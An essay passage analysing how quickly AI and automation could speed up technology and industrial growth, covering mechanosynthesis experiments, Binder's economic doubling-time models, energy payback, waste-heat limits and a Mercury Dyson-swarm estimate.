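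The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. He derived the equation

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

Tsiolkovsky could reject gunpowder and recommend liquid fuels by calculation, without launching anything. To reach orbit, a rocket must be able to change its speed by about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so the fuelled rocket must weigh e^(9.4/4.4) = 8.5 times as much as the part that reaches orbit. Gunpowder gives about 1 km/s, so the rocket would have to weigh 12,000 times as much as that part.

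The writer Arthur C. Clarke described geostationary communications satellites about 19 years before the first one was launched. He saw that three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator, could relay radio, television and telephone signals to almost the whole world. He was right about the orbits but wrong about much of the engineering, since he expected crews to live on board.

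Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes. The interstellar ramjet, by contrast, would probably fail. In 1960, the physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would scoop up the thin hydrogen between the stars with a magnetic field and burn it in a fusion engine. Later physicists calculated that the scoop would probably slow the ship more than the engine could speed it up. They found this problem without building anything, so AI physicists could probably rule out many bad designs the same way.

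A sound design doesn't show how long the technology will take to develop. For much of the 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, few people worked on rockets, and abundant AI labour would remove that kind of delay. But once engineers started work, they had to build engines, watch them fail and build them again. AI would shorten this stage only if it needed fewer tests or could run them faster.

### Drexler and Smalley

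Atomically precise manufacturing, the goal of Yudkowsky's protein shortcut, has a long history of exploratory design. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described "molecular assemblers", machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid or gas and let random motion bring them together.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He said an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit, and they would stick to the atoms they were supposed to release.

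The two men argued further in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes position molecules without them. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but objected that they work only in water and so can't make steel or a silicon crystal. He argued that an assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

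Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in a planned position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He calculated that, with suitable molecules, a tool could perform around a million steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches between 0 and 1. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

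Neither man could settle the matter by argument. In a 2004 letter in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) compared his work to Tsiolkovsky's and to studies of the space elevator, a cable into orbit that nobody has built. The committee noted that proving a structure could exist "does not tell one how to build it", especially when the necessary tools don't exist either. It thought nobody could yet reliably predict the speed or error rate of Drexler's factories.

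### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues broke and formed bonds between silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. Recent experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that wants to sell products based on this kind of manufacturing, have gone further. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual arrangement of a microscope that can image single atoms. Normally a sharp tip moves over a flat surface. The researchers instead gave the moving probe a flat silicon end and stood tall molecules on the surface below it. Each molecule can be used to image the probe's end and can then react with an atom there. To remove a hydrogen atom, they lined it up with a molecule's reactive end, pushed the two together and pulled them apart, without applying a voltage.

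In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same method to add carbon. They first covered the silicon with hydrogen and removed individual hydrogen atoms where they wanted the carbon to go. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon.

| Operation | Successes | Source |
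|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Add two carbon atoms at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Add two carbon atoms to bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned molecule | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

These reactions took place in a vacuum, without fingers, enzymes or water, so Smalley was wrong to think that precise chemistry needed a liquid. The results also support Drexler's claim that engineers can correct a bad reaction by changing the conditions. However, very few such reactions have been demonstrated so far.

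The experiments also give a small example of how far theory can replace laboratory work. When a molecule pulls back after touching the silicon, the carbon can stay on the silicon or return with the molecule. Blue and colleagues calculated the strengths of the two competing bonds as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, too close to predict the outcome confidently. They then replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon, which strengthened the molecule's own bond to 5.488 electronvolts. They expected the new molecule to pull off silicon atoms instead of leaving carbon behind, and it did so every time. Calculation was a good guide when the bond strengths differed this much, but the closer case had to be settled by experiment. A better simulation would let researchers answer more questions without the microscope.

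This work is still very far from a molecular factory. The largest carbon pattern that Cowie and colleagues describe has 18 atoms, added in nine pairs. If each addition succeeds 93 per cent of the time, nine in a row succeed 52 per cent of the time, and a hundred in a row succeed once in about 1,400 attempts. A factory would therefore have to detect and correct its errors. Blue and colleagues took a first step towards this by removing a stray silicon atom.

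Speed is another problem. A machine with a billion atoms would take 16 years to build at one pair of atoms a second, or about eight minutes at Drexler's million steps a second. The present method is far slower than one pair a second, because the researchers approach the surface in tiny steps and take a new image after each one. It also requires extreme cold, usually 4 degrees above absolute zero, although removing silicon also worked at 77 degrees above.

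In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) rejected Smalley's claim that molecular assembly is impossible and predicted that it would help to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s. He now looks right to have rejected that claim, but far too optimistic about the date.

### The cost of checking an answer

In mathematics, AI can make thousands of bad attempts and lose little time or money, because a computer can check a formal proof. OpenAI reported that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026. A version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. This is impressive evidence of reasoning ability, but weak evidence of how quickly AI could develop a new engine.

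Laboratory work is harder to speed up. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), experiments cost far more than generating text, give noisy results and depend on the available instruments and robots. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also warns that a wrong command to a laboratory machine can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people.

Self-driving laboratories speed up some experiments. An algorithm chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next one. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes researchers who used robots to make catalysts for converting carbon dioxide and tested 30 of them in two hours. Scientists also used their knowledge of chemistry to correct the algorithm. Short tests like these can identify a promising catalyst, but they can't show whether it will still work after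 a year in a factory.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how much self-driving labs gain by choosing experiments well. One measure compares the best result an algorithm finds with the best a simpler strategy finds in the same number of experiments. The advantage varied more than a hundredfold between studies, but it consistently peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable. For a recipe with five variables, such as temperature and pressure, that means 50 to 100 experiments. Choosing well saves a lot of work, but these labs still learn mainly by trying things. An AI that understood the chemistry better might start much closer to the answer.

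Medicine has some of the slowest tests. Thanks to years of earlier research, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, so designing it instantly would have saved almost no time. The final trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and researchers had to wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have been quicker, so some of the delay was a choice. But even then, researchers would have had to wait for people's immune systems to respond.

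### When thinking takes no time

Suppose a new machine takes human engineers 40 rounds of work, each with two months of thinking and one month of experiments. They may also have to run the finished machine for two years to see whether it wears out. The table uses these invented figures and adds one improvement in each row:

| Improvement | Time without the final test | Time with the final test |
|---|---|---|
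| None | 10 years | 12 years |
| Thinking takes no time | 3.3 years | 5.3 years |
| Better choices cut the rounds from 40 to 10 | 10 months | 2.8 years |
| Robots finish each experiment in a week | 10 weeks | 2.2 years |

Unlimited thinking speed alone makes development only about three times as fast, even without the final test. The century of progress in a decade that Forethought describes would require development to be ten times as fast, so AI would also have to reduce the number of experiments or run them faster. All three improvements together make development 52 times as fast without the final test and 5.5 times as fast with it.

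Separate projects can run at the same time, but some technologies depend on earlier ones. Drexler expected engineers to use crude molecular machines to build better ones, over several stages. Five projects like the one in the last row would take about a year in sequence without final tests, but eleven years if each had to pass its two-year test before the next could begin. Cotra's figure of a year or two is therefore plausible only if the path to a starship has few slow tests that must be done in sequence.

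AI might avoid some of this waiting. It could heat parts to make them age faster, start the next stage before a test finished, or accept a greater risk of failure. In 1945, the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first testing a complete one, because its physicists trusted the simple design. They did test the more complicated plutonium bomb. But both bombs needed nuclear material made in enormous factories, which better theory could not have replaced.

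## How fast automated industry could copy itself

A new machine changes little until factories can make it in large numbers. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of how quickly the stock of machines could reproduce itself, assuming that AI and robots can do all the work of producing physical goods.

### What industries buy from one another

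Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. According to Binder, the economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

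The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production. An invented economy with two industries shows the method. Its only machine can work in either of them:

- In a steel mill, one machine makes 6 tonnes of steel a year.
- In a workshop, one machine makes one new machine a year, using 3 tonnes of steel.

Labour is free, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. Suppose there are 90 machines to start with:

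| Machines in mills | Machines in workshops | Steel made (tonnes) | Steel the workshops could use (tonnes) | New machines | Gain after wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 360 | 90 | 30 | 21 |
| 30 | 60 | 180 | 180 | 60 | 51 |
| 15 | 75 | 90 | 225 | 30 | 21 |

With 60 machines in the mills, most of the steel piles up unused. With only 15, most of the workshops stand idle. Growth is fastest when the workshops use exactly as much steel as the mills make:

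growth rate = 51 / 90 = 57 per cent a year, and doubling time = 0.69 / 0.57 = 1.2 years.

Either of the other arrangements would take three years to double at its starting pace. For hundreds of industries, the same condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of each industry, A gives the goods that production uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out capital, and B gives the capital that each unit of output requires. The largest growth rate g that satisfies the equation is von Neumann's maximum.

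### The American economy without workers

The American government's latest detailed tables, for 2017, cover 402 industries, and Binder's model uses 398 of them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be free to work in them, but robots would remove that limit.

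The table gives the resulting doubling times in months. Each row adds a cost to the row above.

| What the calculation includes | Today's working hours | Plants staffed around the clock | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in building and installing | 18 | 14 | 9 |
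| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots could repair machines quickly but tools would still wear out and equipment would still need to cool. If everything were reinvested, that would give a doubling time of nine to fourteen months. Forethought reached a similar figure from much simpler ratios. Binder finds comparable rates for other rich countries.

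Robots add little to the total because Binder assumes they are cheap. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour, and works almost all the time, pays for itself in six weeks. Computing is even cheaper if a human brain's work takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, but plausible estimates of that number range over four orders of magnitude. The tables in Binder's series show that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to 18 if plants run around the clock. This contradicts his claim in an AI Frontiers article that such a rise would not slow growth significantly.

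The article also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, which matches its growth rate before accounting for depletion and delays. When the calculation includes both, with a similar share of output going to consumers, the doubling time is 26 months.

Fossil fuels are a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Ignoring construction delays, Binder calculates a doubling time of 17 months for an economy run on nuclear power and 18 months for one run on solar power with four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage would not last the night, so a real solar grid would need more capital and grow more slowly. Overall, he estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one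 to double. If its people also consumed half of what it made, doubling would take more than three years.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

The United States makes the wrong mix of goods for rapid growth:

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder first treats the automated industries as a separate sector that investors have to build from nothing. If the sector grows at rate g, investors add a share s of today's output each year, and each dollar of annual output requires k dollars of capital, then it matches today's economy after

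t = (1 / g) × ln(1 + gk / s).

With g = 0.6 and k = 3, for example, investing 13 per cent of output gives a wait of 4.5 years, and investing 0.1 per cent gives 12.5 years, close to the five and twelve years that Binder reports. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 makes the wait less than three times as long, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own output.

His more realistic model follows 71 industries and keeps consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities are much slower, since they are already large and need a great deal of capital. Every industry needs energy, so Binder uses the output of utilities to stand for the size of the whole economy:

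| Share of output invested | Delay before new capital works | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

Tearing down old buildings for parts would save a few months at most. Much of America's $50 trillion of fixed assets is housing, which would still be occupied and is little use for making machine tools. In the short run, Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might work in factories.

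Even a successful industrial explosion could begin as a soft takeoff. If energy output doubled in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3, it would meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, because a four-year doubling would finish before any one-year doubling did.

### The cost of waiting

A factory under construction uses up steel and machines but produces nothing. The faster the economy grows, the more this waiting costs. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder describes the effect with a single industry. If its machines could grow at rate a without any delay, but new ones start work only after a time τ (tau), the actual growth rate g satisfies

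g = a × e^(−gτ).

| Delay | Doubling time if a = 1 a year | Doubling time if a = 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 25 days |
| 3 months | 10 months | 66 days |
| 1 year | 15 months | 145 days |

Machines that are ten times as productive double in number ten times as fast if there is no construction delay, but only three times as fast if the delay is one year. Better machines therefore lose much of their advantage unless construction speeds up too.

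Delays slow growth moderately in the full American model. An average wait of six months for buildings lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 12, and a wait of two years lengthens it to 17. The average wait is about half the construction time, since builders add materials gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so a typical beam or pipe there would have waited about twelve weeks. Most factories take one to two years to build. Binder models AI-run construction by removing all permit time and using the fastest demonstrated building times.

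### Cheaper machines and older methods

American factories in 2017 were designed for expensive workers and low interest rates. An automated economy would have cheap labour and a shortage of machines, so Binder adapts the production methods. Firms could do without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. This change alone raises the growth rate, including delays, from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

Firms would also choose cheaper machines that wore out sooner. An economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so most of that durability would be worthless. Binder adds better management and more use of cheap robot labour. Together, the four changes give a doubling time of about six months.

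Some older production methods would make doubling even faster. For decades, manufacturers have replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per tonne of steel. Binder's model can use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for 97 comparable industries. Combined with the other changes that still apply, this brings the doubling time below five months.

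His central range is four to eight months, but the evidence for the lower end is thin. It relies on the AI model Claude's estimates, made without measurements, of how far engineers could slim down each kind of equipment. A more reliable calculation gives about seven months. It uses old methods only for goods that the tables can compare in physical units, and removes only what human workers needed.

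A reader of the third part had earlier estimated that a machine shop could copy itself in five weeks, mostly by making everything five times smaller. He argued that most industrial processes speed up as they shrink. Ovens and electric motors are exceptions, and the tiny shop would eventually have to build full-sized machines.

### Energy payback time

Energy sets a separate limit. The energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce the energy it took to build. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day pays this back in ten days. If all its energy goes into making more panels, the number of panels can grow by at most a tenth a day, so

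shortest doubling time = 0.69 × 10 days = 6.9 days.

An economy can't keep doubling faster than its energy supply. Binder calculates that an automated American economy running on today's large solar farms would have a payback time of 1.6 years, far longer than that of any other industry he lists.

Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. With help from Claude, Binder designs a system to last one year. Its panels are plastic films that robots unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. They weigh about 100 grams per square metre and contain two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick. The layers are made from perovskites, a family of crystals that laboratories already use in efficient solar cells.

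In a sunny place, each square metre would supply 40 watts, averaged over day and night, and take 4.08 MJ to make. It would therefore pay back its own energy in

4,080,000 joules / 40 watts = 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

Most of the energy goes into the equipment that stores and moves the power. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the figures are:

| Part of the system | Energy to build, per watt delivered | Contribution to payback time |
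|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 MJ | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 MJ | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 MJ | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |

The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55 per cent of the energy, but the ore costs almost nothing. Researchers have shown that one of the catalysts works for hundreds of hours, but they haven't yet shown that it works for a year.

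The total depends more on weight and distance than on any single cleverly designed part, so a payback time of roughly ten days is fairly believable. It is also not far above the physical minimum, since the same system would need 3.4 days even if every material took only the least energy that thermodynamics allows.

### From ten days to a month

A solar industry also has to build the factories that make its panels and cables. If growth is slow, a factory spreads its energy cost over many years of products. In fast growth, most factories are new and have made very little. For the system in the table, Binder's calculation comes to

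10.4g + 154g² = 1,

where g is the growth rate per day. The second term is the cost of the factories, which rises with the speed of growth. The solution is g = 0.054, or a doubling time of 13 days. At that rate, the average piece of equipment is only 19 days old. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 16 days to handle as much energy as went into building it, so the cell adds nearly as much to the energy cost of the aluminium as the smelting does.

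Delays lengthen the doubling time further:

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to build the solar system | 7 days |
| Time to process materials, install everything and wait for sunrise | 9 days |
| Energy and time to build the factories | 16 days |

Binder's other designs, with shorter lines or no batteries, take between 9 and 23 days. When he adds up to twelve days of transport and idle time at every link in the supply chain, he still gets between ten days and a month. But these figures assume light, efficient factories that nobody has built. With factories as heavy as today's, the system in the table would need 32 days even without these delays. So a month is closer than two weeks to what known factories could support.

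Nanotechnology would face many of the same constraints, because its batteries and cables would be limited by the same chemical bonds and electrical resistance. Tiny machines that used energy where they collected it would avoid most of those constraints, and Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days. The fastest algae double in hours, but they don't generate electricity or send energy across a continent.

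### Caesium, iodine, tin and copper

The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (TW). The next table compares the materials Binder's system would need with known reserves, which are the deposits companies can profitably mine today. Amounts are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Reserves | Power at which reserves run out | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
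| Caesium | 0.31 | At most 0.19 | 60 TW | Perovskites without caesium |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 TW | Iodine from seawater |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW | Other materials in the contact layers |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 TW | Nodules on the sea floor |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 TW | Aluminium |

Caesium and iodine would run short after about two doublings. The solar panels' light-absorbing layers contain both, so a different kind of panel could avoid the problem, though it might be heavier. Copper is important throughout industry, but aluminium can replace it in most cables. For the same current, an aluminium cable is thicker but weighs half as much.

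Binder says copper would run short only after solar panels covered most of the world's land and supplied about 6,000 TW. That would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, more than five times today's reserves. His claim holds only if miners can extract nearly all the copper that geologists expect to exist, including undiscovered deposits. Waste heat might stop the expansion before copper runs short.

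Reserve figures also don't measure how fast mines can produce. Building the first 18 TW of this system would take 16 million tonnes of copper, and the world's mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year. To double world power in two weeks, mines would have to supply about eight months of their current output in that time. Panels that last only a year would also need large recycling plants.

### Mines, chips and complex machines

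A three-year wait for a new mine would barely slow an economy that doubles every year. Builders would have to start mines for an economy eight times as large as the current one, but mining is only about 1 per cent of output. In Binder's model, a tenfold increase in the capital that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year.

If the economy doubled every two weeks, the same three-year wait would be impossible, because the builders would have to plan for 78 doublings, or an economy 3 × 10²³ times as large. Even a six-month project would have to serve an economy 8,000 times as large by the time it opened. Growth at this pace therefore requires mines and smelters that robots can build in weeks.

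The two-week figure applies only to the solar industry. Binder finds that if energy were free, the rest of American industry could double in about five and a half months, compared with seven months when it pays for fossil energy. For the whole economy to double as fast as the solar industry, every other essential industry would need similar improvements. He thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but robots, vehicles and chips might not.

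The most serious doubt concerns computer chips. Making an advanced chip takes about 90 days from blank silicon to finished product. If demand doubled every two weeks, a chip factory would have to start 86 times as many chips each day as it finished. If AI cut the process to 30 days, as Binder assumes, the factory would still have to start more than four times as many. When the economy doubles once a year, a factory with a 90-day process has to start only 1.2 times as many chips as it finishes.

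*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a LessWrong post by someone who has spent more than three years putting AI into chip factories, is much more pessimistic. It estimates that chip output would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year instead of 7 per cent, even if humanoid robots became available immediately. For advanced chips, growth would rise from 14 per cent to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent.

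These figures cover only the next two or three years, when most output would come from existing factories, whereas Binder's annual doubling describes an economy already reorganised for growth. Both can be right, and together they suggest that growth could start even more slowly than his model shows. Replying to a similar worry under his forum name, djbinder, he argued that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so producers could make up for long waits by building more factories. But he also said he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

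Each entry in an input-output table averages old and new products, and cheap and expensive ones, so it can hide a rare machine that only one company knows how to make. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it assumes American industry could use its existing methods to make the specialised parts it now imports.

### Possible growth and likely growth

The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder pointed out that we learn little about how likely such growth is by showing that it is possible. Binder's model assumes a planner who knows what every industry will need and always makes the best investment. Real firms build the wrong factories, wait for permits and pay profits to their owners instead of reinvesting them, and governments may forbid some of the construction.

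Binder's result also depends on full automation of physical production. He accepts that forecasts of slow growth may prove right, but says they would then amount to predicting that full automation won't happen. This is the strongest part of his argument, because someone who grants that robots can do all the work in mines, factories and building sites needs a physical reason to expect ordinary growth, and neither ore nor construction time seems to provide one. But his calculations start only when those robots work reliably, so they can't settle the dispute between Cotra and Lee about whether that is ten years away or fifty.

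Economic growth would be a late sign that such an explosion had begun. In Binder's model, machinery output doubles within months while electricity output takes years to double, so orders for machine tools would surge first.

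## The limits of Earth and the step to the Sun's full output

If automated industry doubled every year or so, as Binder calculates, it would outgrow the Earth in little more than a decade. It would produce too much heat long before it ran out of rock, because machines eventually turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

### Six doublings to a warmer planet

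People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, according to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. That is an average of about 20 terawatts (TW). The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 TW of sunlight, so waste heat would equal 1 per cent of it at 1,200 TW, or 60 times today's energy use:

log₂(60) = 5.9 doublings.

At the industrial era's 2 per cent annual growth, six doublings take about two centuries. They take six years at one doubling a year, and six months at one doubling a month.

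A planet radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If Q is the waste heat, E is the absorbed sunlight and T₀ is the present average temperature (288 degrees above absolute zero, or 15°C), the warming is

T₀ × [(1 + Q/E)^(1/4) − 1].

| Waste heat | Share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.02% | 0 | 0.01°C |
| 1,200 TW | 1% | 6 | 0.7°C |
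| 10,000 TW | 9% | 9 | 6°C |
| 88,000 TW | 72% | 12 | 42°C |

Balbi and Lingam chose the last two levels of warming as thresholds. In some models, a rapid rise of 6°C could make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and a rise of around 42°C might cause the Earth to lose much of its water to space. They calculate that even 1 per cent annual growth in energy use would make a planet like ours uninhabitable within about 1,000 years.

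The formula probably underestimates the warming. In one comparison it gave 0.36°C where detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. It also ignores feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warm air holds. Waste heat at 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight comes to 2.4 watts per square metre, almost as much as the 2.7 watts that human greenhouse gases now add. By standard estimates, that much heat would eventually warm the Earth by nearly 2°C. The oceans would delay the warming, so an economy that doubled every month could go far past a safe level of waste heat before anyone felt the full effect.

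### Why solar power adds less heat

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they redirect energy that already flows through the climate. Fossil and nuclear fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. The label is nearly right, but solar panels are darker than most land, so they absorb some sunlight that the ground would have reflected.

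Suppose 1,000 watts of sunlight fall on a patch of land that reflects 300 and absorbs 700. A solar panel in the same place reflects 100 and absorbs 900, of which it turns 200 into electricity. All 900 watts end up as heat, including the electricity once someone uses it, so the panel adds 200 watts of heat, or one watt for each watt of electricity. A nuclear power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three watts of heat per watt of electricity. A solar panel twice as efficient would add half a watt, and a panel floating on dark water might add none.

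Solar power is limited by land area instead. Binder's thin panels would cover most of the world's land at about 6,000 TW, roughly eight doublings from today. If they added one watt of heat per watt of power, the Earth would warm by about 3.5°C. Collecting sunlight in orbit and beaming it down wouldn't avoid the warming, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth and all of it would become extra heat.

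Engineers could also shade the planet to make room for more waste heat. But even if they blocked all sunlight, industry could release only about 120,000 TW without warming the planet, because that is how much the Earth radiates at its present temperature. Energy use would reach that level in less than 13 doublings. Forethought's upper estimate is a 10,000-fold increase in energy use, which would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Better efficiency gains little time against exponential growth, since cutting waste heat tenfold delays each threshold by only 3.3 doublings.

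Energy use might stop growing. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) compares energy use in ten scenarios for the next thousand years with the sunlight available in the region that people occupy. Energy use stays below that limit in all ten, and a civilisation can spread out without using all the energy within its reach. But an industry that keeps doubling eventually has to expand beyond Earth to get enough energy.

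### What leaving costs

A kilogram in low orbit has about 33 megajoules (MJ) more energy than one on the ground, which is 9 kilowatt-hours, or about a dollar's worth of electricity. Rockets use far more because they also have to lift their fuel. SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever built, burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane and is meant to carry about 100 tonnes, so it uses about 500 MJ per kilogram of cargo. At that rate, launching a billion tonnes a year, about half the weight of the steel the world makes annually, would take 16 TW, nearly as much as people use for everything today. Earth's industry therefore can't move into space and can only send a small factory that grows there.

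Launch capacity is still tiny. Rockets carried 2,867 tonnes to orbit in 2025, including 2,330 tonnes on SpaceX's Falcons, according to Kadoa's *SpaceX Launches More Mass to Orbit Than the Rest of the World* (2026). *Satellite statistics*, from Jonathan's Space Pages, puts the total at 3,194 tonnes, and BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches 2025 Year in Review* puts it at about 2,700. More than half of the mass was SpaceX's own Starlink internet satellites.

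Starship could raise these figures a great deal. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 satellites (Spaceflight Now, *Starship returns to Earth*, 2026). They weighed about 52 tonnes in total, according to *全球民商火箭位次出炉* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Starship reached orbit again on 13 November, but SpaceX called off a plan to catch the booster for reuse (Dinner, *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*, 2026). In August the company had said Starship would probably fly at least once a day within a year (Wall, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*, 2026). Daily flights carrying 52 tonnes each would lift 19,000 tonnes a year, six times the world total for 2025, but Starship is still far from that rate, with two orbital flights in seven weeks.

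A factory that could supply itself might fit within such a budget. In 1980, a NASA study designed a 100-tonne factory for the Moon that was supposed to copy itself in a year. The same year, the engineer Robert Freitas designed a self-copying space probe whose factory weighed 500 tonnes. The probe would have needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered its fuel slowly. Nobody has built either one, and the hardest part is making everything on site. A factory that could smelt its own metal but had to import its computer chips could grow only as fast as rockets delivered the chips.

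### Taking Mercury apart

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 19 trillion times present human energy use. Our energy use would have to double 44 times to reach that level. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation could capture its star's output by surrounding the star with objects on independent orbits. Such a cloud of collectors is now called a Dyson swarm.

The best-known estimate of how long one would take to build comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, who wanted the energy to launch probes to other galaxies. They developed an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury, and chose Mercury because it is close to the Sun and rich in metal. Machines mine the planet, throw the material into space and turn it into collectors, which beam power back for more mining. The two researchers assume that:

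- the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- a third of the sunlight that hits the collectors becomes useful power;
- a tenth of that power lifts material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing or is lost;
- turning material into working collectors takes five years;
- half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors.

The collectors are mostly thin mirrors that focus sunlight on engines or solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass spread over a sphere the size of its orbit would give 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the same as an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

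The first cycle goes like this in round numbers:

1. Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, or 9 billion watts per square kilometre. A third of that is 3 billion watts.
2. A tenth of this power, 300 million watts, lifts material. A kilogram needs 9 MJ to escape Mercury's gravity, so the machines lift 33 kilograms a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years.
3. Half of that material becomes collectors. At 3.9 kilograms per square metre, it makes about 670 square kilometres of them.

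Each five-year cycle multiplies the swarm's area by about 670. A complete swarm needs 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, which is more than 670⁵ but less than 670⁶, so building it from one square kilometre takes six cycles, or 30 years.

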